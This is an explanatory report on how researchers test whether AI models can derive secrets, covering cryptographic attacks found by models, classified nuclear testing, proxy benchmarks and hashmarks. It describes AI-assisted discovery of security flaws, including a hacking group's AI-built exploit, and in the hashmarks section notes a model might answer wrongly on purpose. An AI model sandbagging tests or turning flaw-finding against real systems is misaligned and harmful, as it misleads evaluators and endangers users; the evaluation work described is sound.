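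A cleaner test used Python, a programming language created decades after 1930. The researchers showed models trained on old text some example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each of a series of problems. The models solved a few, and larger models solved more. All the correct solutions were single lines or small changes to an example. For instance, one model wrote the decoding function for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding function to a minus. It correctly used subtraction to reverse addition, but it took most of the program from the prompt.

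Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has run something close to Hassabis's test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by *Nature*, describes how Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. For example, he described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment with an elevator. The model once produced the hypothesis that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

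Hla's test was easier than the one Hassabis proposed, because someone who knew the answers had chosen the clues. One clue, the elevator thought experiment, was among Einstein's main steps towards general relativity. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a page for one version of the model, Hla also trained it to reason about observations that contradict 19th-century physics. A scientist in 1900, by contrast, would first have had to notice which of many odd results mattered. Another page, Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900 and offers a more strictly filtered one.

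The models were small, however. The filtered version has 3.29 billion parameters, and the training text of about 22 billion tokens was less than a tenth of what Levine and colleagues used. A failure could mean that language models cannot make this kind of discovery, or just that this one had too little to learn from. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. This kind of test may therefore never be possible with models as capable as current ones, unless researchers find a way to train them on much less text.

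Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks size is not the problem. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of coming up with them, because there was too little experimental data to learn them from. An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, which Zhang also describes, offers some support for this argument. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but not the law, and produced a different, incorrect law for each system. Mullainathan nevertheless regards an AI system's refutation in May 2026 of an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture as a real conceptual advance, which makes Zahavy's claim of structural incapacity harder to defend.

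Even if Zahavy is right, the limit would protect few of the secrets discussed so far. To identify who wrote a review or which country a redaction hides, a model only has to choose the best of many known possibilities. Imran and colleagues tested this kind of abduction, whereas Zahavy uses the term for inventing an explanation nobody has thought of. The limit would matter more for a technical secret that rests on an unpublished principle.

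### From planted facts to real secrets

The experiments with planted facts made inference easier than it would be with a real secret. In the city experiment, every document was about one of the five hidden cities, with thousands for each. The traces of a real secret might amount to a few sentences, some of them wrong, among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous facts in this way, though they noted that the greater variety of real training data might help as well as hinder. The models also already knew the answers. GPT-3.5 had read about Paris many times and only had to connect it to a new label, whereas a model would not already know an unpublished measurement.

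In another respect the conditions made the task harder, because the models had to answer immediately and without any documents. Someone looking for a secret would more likely collect the relevant documents, or let an agent search for them, and give a current model time to reason. The out-of-context experiments are therefore most relevant to a developer who wants to know what a model might have learned unnoticed during training, and are a poor guide to what a determined user could derive with a model's help.

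Results also depend on which facts researchers choose to stand in for secrets. In a second experiment, Rollings and Oard used a database of linked facts, such as which actor appeared in which film. They picked 150 facts at random as secrets and tested three specialized programs that had never seen them. All three programs could infer 21 of the secrets from the public part of the database alone, so withholding further documents would not have protected these. None of the programs could infer another 46, even with the documents under review. For 35 more, no single redaction was enough. A reviewer could have made the remaining 48 safer by removing one fact.

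The programs had an easy task, since they only had to rank the true fact above 100 false ones, many of them absurd. When the researchers repeated the test with secrets that tended to involve the same people and things, as real secrets often do, the number of secrets that a single redaction could make safer rose from 48 to 72, and a different program became the best at inferring them. Rollings and Oard consider using real secrets instead, but point out that other researchers might have to wait decades for the test material to be released before they could reproduce the results.

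## Case reports of AI finding unknown security weaknesses

Finding an unknown security weakness is the clearest case of a model deriving sensitive information that nobody knew before. No document describes the weakness, so researchers have nothing to withhold, and a model that finds it cannot have recalled it or looked it up. The weakness is sensitive as soon as it is found, because anyone who learns of it can exploit it until the system's owners fix it.

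People can often check whether a weakness reported by a model is real. If an attack is supposed to recover secret keys, an examiner can generate a random key and see whether the attack recovers it. Scientific American makes a similar point about factoring, or splitting a huge number into primes. The primes are hard to find, which protects the widely used RSA system, but anyone can check them by division.

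Proving that a finding is new takes more work, because an obscure paper may already contain it. An earlier discovery that hackers or an intelligence service kept secret matters less, because it probably would not have reached the training data.

### The HAWK signature scheme

The best-documented case concerns HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. Its designers included Leiden University researchers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and meant it to withstand future quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then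 found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. This reduces the attacker's work by far more than half, because each bit of key strength doubles that work. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes this as the difference between an impractical attack and one that takes a few hours on one server.

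Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme, so no user was at risk. But restoring the original security would require doubling the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Birch reports that the designers confirmed the finding. They withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

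The work was supervised by one Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was no expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and who mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and could read published research, which had already established what kind of weakness would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find it in HAWK. As with Piper's drafts, the model had access to some of the premises but not the conclusion.

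The same day, Anthropic published a second result that was much harder to check. Mythos made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and the weakened version has seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. Even with the improvement, the attack needs far more computation than anyone can carry out. The model took about a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), calls the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality".

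Researchers can therefore prove right away that an attack works only if it needs little enough computation to run. Anthropic is more confident about a later attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, because it runs in less than an hour on a desktop computer and researchers can test it on random keys.

### Two results on 1024-bit RSA

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported two results on RSA with 1024-bit keys, which NIST no longer allows for new signatures. According to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026), the company's AI agents worked with cryptographers and found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with fewer resources than before, but keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

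Unlike most case reports, the signature result has a direct baseline, because another group had run the same attack on the same key in September. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the earlier run used 1,380 core-years of computing (one core-year is one processor core working for a year) and lasted five months. DeepMind's run used 391 core-years and took 3.2 days.

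Most of the roughly 47-fold gain in speed came from having more hardware. If the earlier group computed throughout the five months, it used about 3,300 cores on average, compared with about 45,000 for DeepMind. The agents themselves reduced the computing by a factor of 3.5, which Antipov attributes mainly to better code and organization, not to a new way of breaking RSA. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments, and no human had to debug the code.

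The result also falls short of a real attack. DeepMind used a software imitation of the signing device, whereas the earlier group used actual hardware. An attacker would need the device to answer about four billion requests. For some other signatures, DeepMind estimates a new method is about 1,600 times better than the old one, but it has not run that method at a realistic size.

The second result is a factoring method that nobody has implemented yet. After a preparation step that takes about as much work as breaking one key, each key would take about a thirtieth of the usual work. This saves nothing on a single key, but a hundred keys would take about as much work as four do now. The estimate comes from a mathematical model.

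DeepMind's signature experiment mainly measures engineering, while HAWK is closer to a test of discovery. Two factoring records from September 2026 also mainly reflect engineering. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), AI systems wrote and managed the software for both, but the underlying method was unchanged. The first record, for a 260-digit number, took about three weeks and cost about $400,000 in computing.

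The AI's share of that work is disputed. Scientific American reported that the person who announced the factors had apparently used no AI, though accounts conflicted and he had given few details. Anyone can check the factors by division, but there is no similar way to check how much of the work a person did.

### Previously unknown software flaws

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws on its own in almost every program the company tried, including several major encryption libraries. The flaws in those libraries were programmers' mistakes, which can make a system insecure even if the mathematics behind it is sound.

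In its July announcement, Anthropic did not say how many programs "almost every" refers to or how it chose them, so the phrase is hard to interpret as a success rate. The claim also counts programs in which the model found at least one flaw, rather than the share of flaws it found. If a program has 50 unknown flaws and a model finds one, the program counts as a success although recall is only 2 percent. In a real case, nobody knows the total number of flaws. Precision is easier to measure because a program's developers can confirm or reject each flaw the model reports.

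Hackers have also used models to find flaws. In May 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported the first hacking group it had seen using an AI-generated exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers (Curry, 2026, *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*). The exploit was meant to bypass multifactor authentication, the extra check that many sites require after a password. According to *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, a summary of Google's findings, the hackers had also used a language model to find the flaw, which was in a popular tool for administering websites.

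This case is better evidence of real danger than a laboratory demonstration, because the hackers intended harm. It is weaker as a measurement, since the hackers had no reason to publish their costs or failures and Google can report only the attacks that somebody notices.

### What case reports leave out

A success sets only a lower bound on a model's capability. Anthropic goes further and concludes that Claude can do cryptographic research at the level of top experts. The HAWK attack supports this for one problem, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed on others.

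Estimating the typical cost of a break requires knowing the number of attempts, including failures. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on each of 20 systems and breaks one. It can truthfully report a break that cost $100,000, but it spent $2 million in total to get it. Anthropic disclosed some failures. In the first AES runs, Claude stopped because it concluded that an improvement was impossible, and it made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. But Anthropic did not list every system it had tried, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

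How HAWK was chosen as the target also affects what the result shows about the model's ability. HAWK was one of nine candidates left in NIST's competition and the only one from its branch of cryptography, according to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*. If Anthropic tried all nine and broke one, the model's success rate was about 11 percent. If the researcher picked HAWK because it looked vulnerable, part of the achievement was human judgment. Anthropic did not make clear in its announcement which is closer to the truth.

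In November 2026, Anthropic showed members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) new results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards designed to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Anthropic also said it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the more conservative designs.

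CIRG considers the lack of a better attack on the conservative designs meaningful evidence that those designs are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the models tried, since a month of failed attempts is much more reassuring than an afternoon of them. CIRG therefore urges AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. Outsiders could then use the failures as measurements and start to calculate rates.

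The human baseline is still missing. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years, but no published figure shows how many hours they spent looking for this kind of weakness. People also find serious flaws late in the process. Anthropic mentions SIKE, an earlier NIST candidate that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Nobody has given specialists $100,000 to attack HAWK, so it is unclear whether they would have found the same weakness. The model's 60 hours also can't be fairly compared with human working time, because several copies were working at once.

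The model may plausibly have succeeded because it was inexpensive to run and persistent, not because it was more skillful than the reviewers. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on automated code-breaking, suggests that some systems have been secure only because human attention is scarce, and that AI agents will remove this protection. Whether a model succeeds through persistence or skill matters little to people who rely on such a system, but it does matter for predicting what models will find next. Inexpensive, persistent searching would mostly expose neglected systems, while superior skill would also threaten those that experts have studied for decades. The same paper reports that models without specially designed tools get stuck on difficult code-breaking problems, so a case report measures a model together with its tools and supervisor.

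### Benchmarks of known flaws

An examiner can calculate a model's success rate by testing it on known flaws. The examiner could collect versions of programs from before their developers fixed a flaw, and count how many of the flaws the model finds. The examiner can also compare several models on the same programs, or measure how the success rate changes with the token budget.

The drawback is that a model may again recall the answer from its training data, because developers who fix a flaw usually publish the corrected code, and often a description of the problem. The examiner can avoid this by using only flaws published after the model's training data ends, but this leaves fewer cases, and the next model's training data may include those too.

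Known flaws also differ from unknown ones in difficulty. People have already found every flaw in the benchmark, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find flaws that experts miss. And if every program contains a flaw, a model can score well without ever having to decide that a program is safe. In real use, a model that raises many false alarms would waste its users' time, as would an agent that names someone for every anonymous account. A better benchmark would include repaired programs and count how often the model reports a flaw that is no longer there.

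Ciphers avoid some of these problems. An examiner can create a new random key for every test, so the model cannot have memorized the key, though it may remember a published method of attack. Weakened versions of a cipher, with different numbers of rounds, vary in difficulty, and the best published attack on each shows how far people have got. A model that beats that attack has found something new, so one test can measure both recall of known methods and discovery. Anthropic and researchers at three universities have built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of many ciphers for testing models.

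### What outsiders can check

Security researchers usually practice responsible disclosure, which means telling the people responsible for a system about a flaw privately and giving them time to respond before publishing it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and published it in late July. Because nobody was using HAWK, Anthropic could release the full details and code that demonstrates the attack. A flaw in software that millions of people use may have to stay secret for much longer, so the findings that matter most for security are often the hardest for outsiders to check.

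The lattice results show how much publication helps. Anthropic shared them with cryptographers on November 16 and published them two weeks later. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that in the meantime, false claims spread on social media that AI had broken RSA. One day after publication, Ryan (2026) could explain in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. By then, CIRG had found that using it against the current standards would take vastly more computation than attacks that are already impractical.

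On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Outsiders had much less information about this case. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the warning referred to Anthropic's published work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the warning came from separate, unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

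In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is a fair reading of the public record, which doesn't include the findings behind the government warning. Without those findings, outsiders cannot judge which systems the models weakened, by how much or at what cost.

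## Testing when the correct answers are secret

Only someone who knows the correct answer can check a model's answer. To test whether a model can derive a nuclear weapons secret, the examiner must already know that secret. Few people do, and they can't publish the test because its answer key would reveal the secret.

Grades can themselves reveal secret answers. Suppose a model suggests three values for a secret measurement and an official marks the second one correct. The developer now knows the value, even though the model was only guessing. To avoid this, officials have to report only a summary of the results, which is less useful to a developer trying to fix a specific weakness.

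Most of the dangerous facts in biology are scattered across research papers or known mainly to people with laboratory experience, rather than held as state secrets. A good set of questions and answers would collect them in one place. Bricman (2023) warns in *Hashmarks* that an ordinary public benchmark on bioterrorism would in effect be an FAQ for bioterrorists.

### The "born secret" rule

In the United States, information normally becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Princeton CITP explains, certain information about nuclear weapon design is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private company or a student worked it out independently. Communicating such data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The government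 can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break this law.

The best-known test of this "born secret" rule came in 1979. The writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and government employees and wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy sued to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article combined concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This argument relied on the mosaic effect. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

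Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, who wrote the Princeton post, argue that the rule may also cover AI models. If a model explained how to build a nuclear bomb, it could be communicating restricted data even if it had only combined public sources. They think a developer would face a "high chance" of liability. The law's intent requirement might not protect the developer, because the judge in 1979 treated the magazine as having reason to expect harm once the government had shown the article could cause it. A company that has publicly warned about its own models' nuclear risks would be in an even weaker position.

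Zhang and Henderson also suggest that a model might itself be restricted data if anyone can download it and extract nuclear secrets from it. If a company runs the model behind effective filters, perhaps only the model's outputs would be restricted data.

The argument relies on an analogy with one preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts. A court might also distinguish a magazine that chose to print an article from a company whose chatbot answered a stranger. But the legal uncertainty alone is enough to discourage independent testing. A university researcher who asked a model for a weapon design could not know in advance whether a correct answer would be legal to share, or tell whether the answer was correct without asking the government. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a testing process open to smaller developers, who lack the large companies'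 contacts.

### Classified tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, has the correct answers. It began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. NNSA staff tried to get the models to reveal information that could help someone misuse nuclear technology, for instance to develop weapons. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

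Testing models against secret answers could help settle Khlaaf's objection that a model cannot reveal secrets it never had access to. A fact that has never been public should not be in the training data, so if a model states it, the model probably derived it. Only an examiner with a security clearance can distinguish such a fact from a plausible invention. Anyone interpreting the results would still need to know how many wrong answers the model gave and whether the fact had ever leaked.

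### What the 96 percent measures

One product of this work became public in August 2025, when Anthropic announced the filter for nuclear conversations that Khlaaf criticized. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts these conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic and the NNSA developed it together after the agency had spent a year testing Claude. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, written so that it could be shared outside the government, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list.

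The NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts. It used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of them, each meant to be either concerning or harmless, and the agency checked that the classifier's scores matched these labels. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and sorted 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

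All of the classifier's errors were concerning prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts, which was 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent (3.8 / 5.2) of the prompts in the test set were concerning. That share is unusually high, since such conversations are rare in real use.

The absence of false alarms is therefore only weakly reassuring. About 80 of the 300 prompts would have been harmless, and zero errors in 80 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4 percent. Even a 1 percent rate would make most warnings wrong if concerning conversations were rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are concerning, and that the classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be right.

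The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to some of Claude's real conversations. When nuclear weapons were in the news because of events in the Middle East, it flagged some people who were only discussing current affairs. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running, though their prompts were deliberately suspicious. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them.

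The classifier sorts prompts by the topic of the conversation and what the user seems to want. It could sort every prompt correctly whether or not Claude could design a weapon, so none of these figures measures what Claude can derive.

### What the US government has ordered

In October 2024, a White House national security memorandum known as NSM-25 ordered classified tests of AI models (document 202400945 in the *Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents*). Section 3.3(f)(iii), which covers nuclear risks, directed the Department of Energy, working mainly through the NNSA, to seek the ability to test models quickly and systematically, using restricted data where necessary. The department was to finish its first evaluation by April 2025 and within 30 days of receiving a model. It had to test models largely as they were and, where appropriate, after extra training that might improve their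 performance.

The plans for chemistry and biology were less advanced. Section 3.3(g) called for a roadmap and a pilot project, and required safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. Outside these classified programs, the Commerce Department was to lead voluntary unclassified testing for all risks except nuclear ones. The memorandum also told agencies to consider how AI might affect decisions to declassify documents, because AI systems had already extracted information from redacted and anonymized data.

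In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the Department of Energy welcomed the NNSA's leading role, but more than a year later the NNSA still lacked the means to carry it out fully. *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, a page from TMF, the federal fund that pays for technology upgrades, gives one reason for a project begun in December 2025: limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The approved funding of about $28.4 million also covers wildfire monitoring and a tool for radiation emergencies.

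The NNSA's work with Anthropic became uncertain in early 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

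On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly and making sure it is reliable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and a burden on AI adoption. The new memorandum's public text does not require tests of whether models can reveal nuclear secrets. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain such a requirement, so outsiders can't tell whether the testing requirement has ended or become secret.

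Other testing continues under voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests in classified environments. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but the announcement doesn't give their results. Developers often give the center versions with weakened or no safeguards, which reduces the risk of mistaking a refusal for inability.

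Testing is most secretive in computer security. An executive order of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to maintain a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and developers may never learn how their models scored (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that companies can neither see nor contest this benchmark. Companies can decline the next step, which is to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not create a licensing system (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The NSA wants access to all models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

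Two members of Congress have proposed a seven-year program to test AI models for nuclear risks. They introduced their bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), in the House in July. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), it would apply to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. These companies would have to give the national laboratories enough access for a meaningful test, and the Department of Energy would report to Congress within a year on the capabilities and risks it observed.

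### Public questions as a proxy

Researchers without access to the secret answers can test models on related knowledge that is safe to publish. The most widely used set of such questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a group of academics released in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts wrote questions about what someone would need to know before attempting anything dangerous, then removed those that seemed too sensitive to publish. Glukhov and colleagues took the questions for their leakage experiments from this benchmark.

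A low score is more informative than a high one. If a model was trying and still couldn't answer questions about the basics, it is unlikely to manage the dangerous steps that depend on them. A high score shows that the model has knowledge that many students and medical researchers also have. The benchmark deliberately doesn't test whether the model could get from that knowledge to something hazardous.

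WMDP is also a poor test of derivation. Many of its answers appear in textbooks and papers, so a model can recall them instead of deriving them, and the questions have been online since 2024. With four options per question, blind guessing gets 25 percent right. The benchmark is better suited to comparing a model before and after its developer has tried to remove hazardous knowledge, since a large drop in score shows that the attempt had some effect.

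### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge its responses from their own knowledge, so nobody has to write down the correct answers. The NNSA's tests of Claude worked largely this way.

Unlike a fixed list of questions, specialists can ask follow-up questions, give credit for partly correct answers, and notice when a model offers a dangerous general idea without the details. They can also recognize advice that sounds expert but would fail in practice.

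The results are hard to compare, however, because one specialist may be better than another at drawing out a model's knowledge, or may have more time. If a report concludes that "the model gave concerning answers", readers need to know how many questions the specialists asked and whether a search engine would have been just as helpful. Without such a baseline, an examiner can mistake an alarming subject for an alarming ability in the model. The specialists' reasons may also have to stay secret, which prevents outsiders from checking their judgment.

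### Trials with and without a model

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give both the same task and internet access, and let only one group use the model. The group without the model is the baseline, and the difference between the groups' results, often called uplift, measures how much the model helped.

OpenAI reported an early trial of this kind in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and specialists graded their written answers. On a ten-point accuracy scale, participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher on average, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

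Written answers don't show whether someone could carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) therefore tested 153 beginners in a laboratory on harmless tasks that stood in for dangerous ones. Of those with access to models, 5.2 percent (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (five people) of those who had only the internet. These are far too few people to show which group did better. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so access could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

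Such trials come closest to answering the question that matters for security, which is whether a person could do more harm with the model than without it. But they are slow and expensive. Participants in the laboratory study used models from mid-2025, and newer, more capable ones existed by the time the results appeared. A trial also can't show whether the model helped by deriving a fact, recalling one, or explaining an ordinary laboratory manual. And volunteers working on harmless tasks may not behave like a determined attacker.

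### Hashmarks

Bricman proposed a way to publish a test without publishing its answers. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The string is easy to compute from the text, but recovering the text from the string is practically impossible. Websites store passwords in this form so they can check what a user types without keeping the password itself.

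To make a "hashmark", several experts write questions with short answers. They hash each answer and send the questions and hashes to an organizer, who never sees the answers. The organizer passes each question to the other experts, who either answer it and hash the result or leave it blank. If too few answer, or if their hashes differ, the organizer drops the question. The published hashmark contains the remaining questions in plain text and their hashed answers. Anyone can then ask a model one of the questions, hash its reply in the same way, and check whether the result matches the published hash.

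The method's basic weakness is that an attacker can hash guesses too. If a question asked which country a redaction hides, as with the message about Egypt, an ordinary computer could hash the names of all 200 or so countries almost instantly. Bricman's remedy is a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core, but 200 guesses would still take only about three hours. Trying a million possible answers would take one core nearly two years, though an attacker who rented a thousand cores could finish in 17 hours.

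Bricman also adds the question to each answer before hashing it. This prevents an attacker from hashing a list of likely answers once and reusing the hashes for every question, but the attacker can still hash likely answers to a single question.

Language models make guessing more efficient because they can put the most likely answers first. If a model's first guess is usually wrong but the right answer is often among its first hundred, an attacker can find it in under two hours on one core. Bricman acknowledges that the method has no special defense against this. He suggests that such a model already has part of the knowledge, and that one could measure how much by how efficiently the model narrows down the possibilities. The formal measures do something similar when they express an answer's value in bits.

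A question therefore needs an answer that is obscure but has only one correct form. "Egypt" and "Arab Republic of Egypt" produce different hashes, so a model could know the answer and still be marked wrong. This limits hashmarks to names, numbers and similar facts. They can't test whether a model could plan an experiment or explain a design, which may matter more than whether it knows a name.

A hashmark also does not guarantee honest results. A company could run the test privately and report a lower score than its model achieved, or the model could give wrong answers on purpose. Bricman hopes that cryptographic proofs may one day solve the problem of false reporting, but for now he considers the method useful only to people who really want to know what their own models can do.

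The published questions could also draw attention to dangerous topics, and hiding the answers might make people more curious. Bricman suggests mixing in many harmless questions to waste an attacker's time, but this would make the score harder to interpret. If only 10 percent of the questions were dangerous, a model could score 90 percent without answering any dangerous question correctly, and a model that answered all the dangerous questions but no others would score only 10 percent.

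Using hashmarks for state secrets is also risky because a hashmark confirms a correct guess to anyone who makes it, including a foreign intelligence service. Klein worried that analysts working from redacted documents could sort a few good guesses from many bad ones, and a published hash would let them do so by checking each guess. Hashmarks thus seem better suited to obscure technical facts that many specialists already know than to classified ones. Bricman's paper describes the method but does not test it on a model.

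### What developers report about biology and chemistry

Companies publish some of their conclusions in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covered most of the substitutes described above, including expert red-teaming, questions about bioweapons, and trials of how much the models helped people acquire such weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

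The 2026 cards distinguish between known weapons, which Anthropic labels CB-1, and novel ones, which it labels CB-2. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It describes this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thinks that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the levels in its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

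The two levels roughly match the difference between facts that are new to the user and facts that are new to the world. A model can help with a known weapon by recalling or finding existing information. To help with a novel weapon, it would have to derive something, and no examiner has the answer because nobody has made the weapon. With HAWK, Anthropic could run the attack and see whether it worked. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a biological weapon, so the examiner has to use harmless design problems and expert opinion, then judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

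The quality of the evidence behind a "no" therefore matters a great deal. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions about the later Claude Mythos 5.1, explains that those conclusions depend on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher level that Anthropic had introduced since May 2026. They urge the company to develop new automated tests with outside partners, run more evaluations with people, and commission independent assessments of the risk.

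## How elicitation changes the measured capability

A model's failure at a task is weak evidence that it cannot do the task unless testers made a strong attempt to get it to succeed. If they ask one plain question and allow no tools, the model may fail only because the elicitation was weak. The table lists what testers can vary, using the example of a model that has to identify who wrote an anonymous text.

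| What varies | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Explaining the purpose of the test |
| Examples | Showing other texts together with their authors |
| Tools | Allowing web search |
| Agent software | Running the model inside a program that makes it plan, search and review its work |
| Token budget | Letting the model read and write ten million tokens instead of ten thousand |
| Number of attempts | Accepting ten names instead of one |
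| Feedback | Telling the model that a name is wrong, so that it can try another |
| Extra training | Fine-tuning the model on texts whose authors the tester knows |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, includes many of these techniques in its guidance, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. According to AISI, such techniques can improve a model's performance as much as increasing its training compute five to twenty times would. AISI asks testers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and report both the techniques that helped and those that did not.

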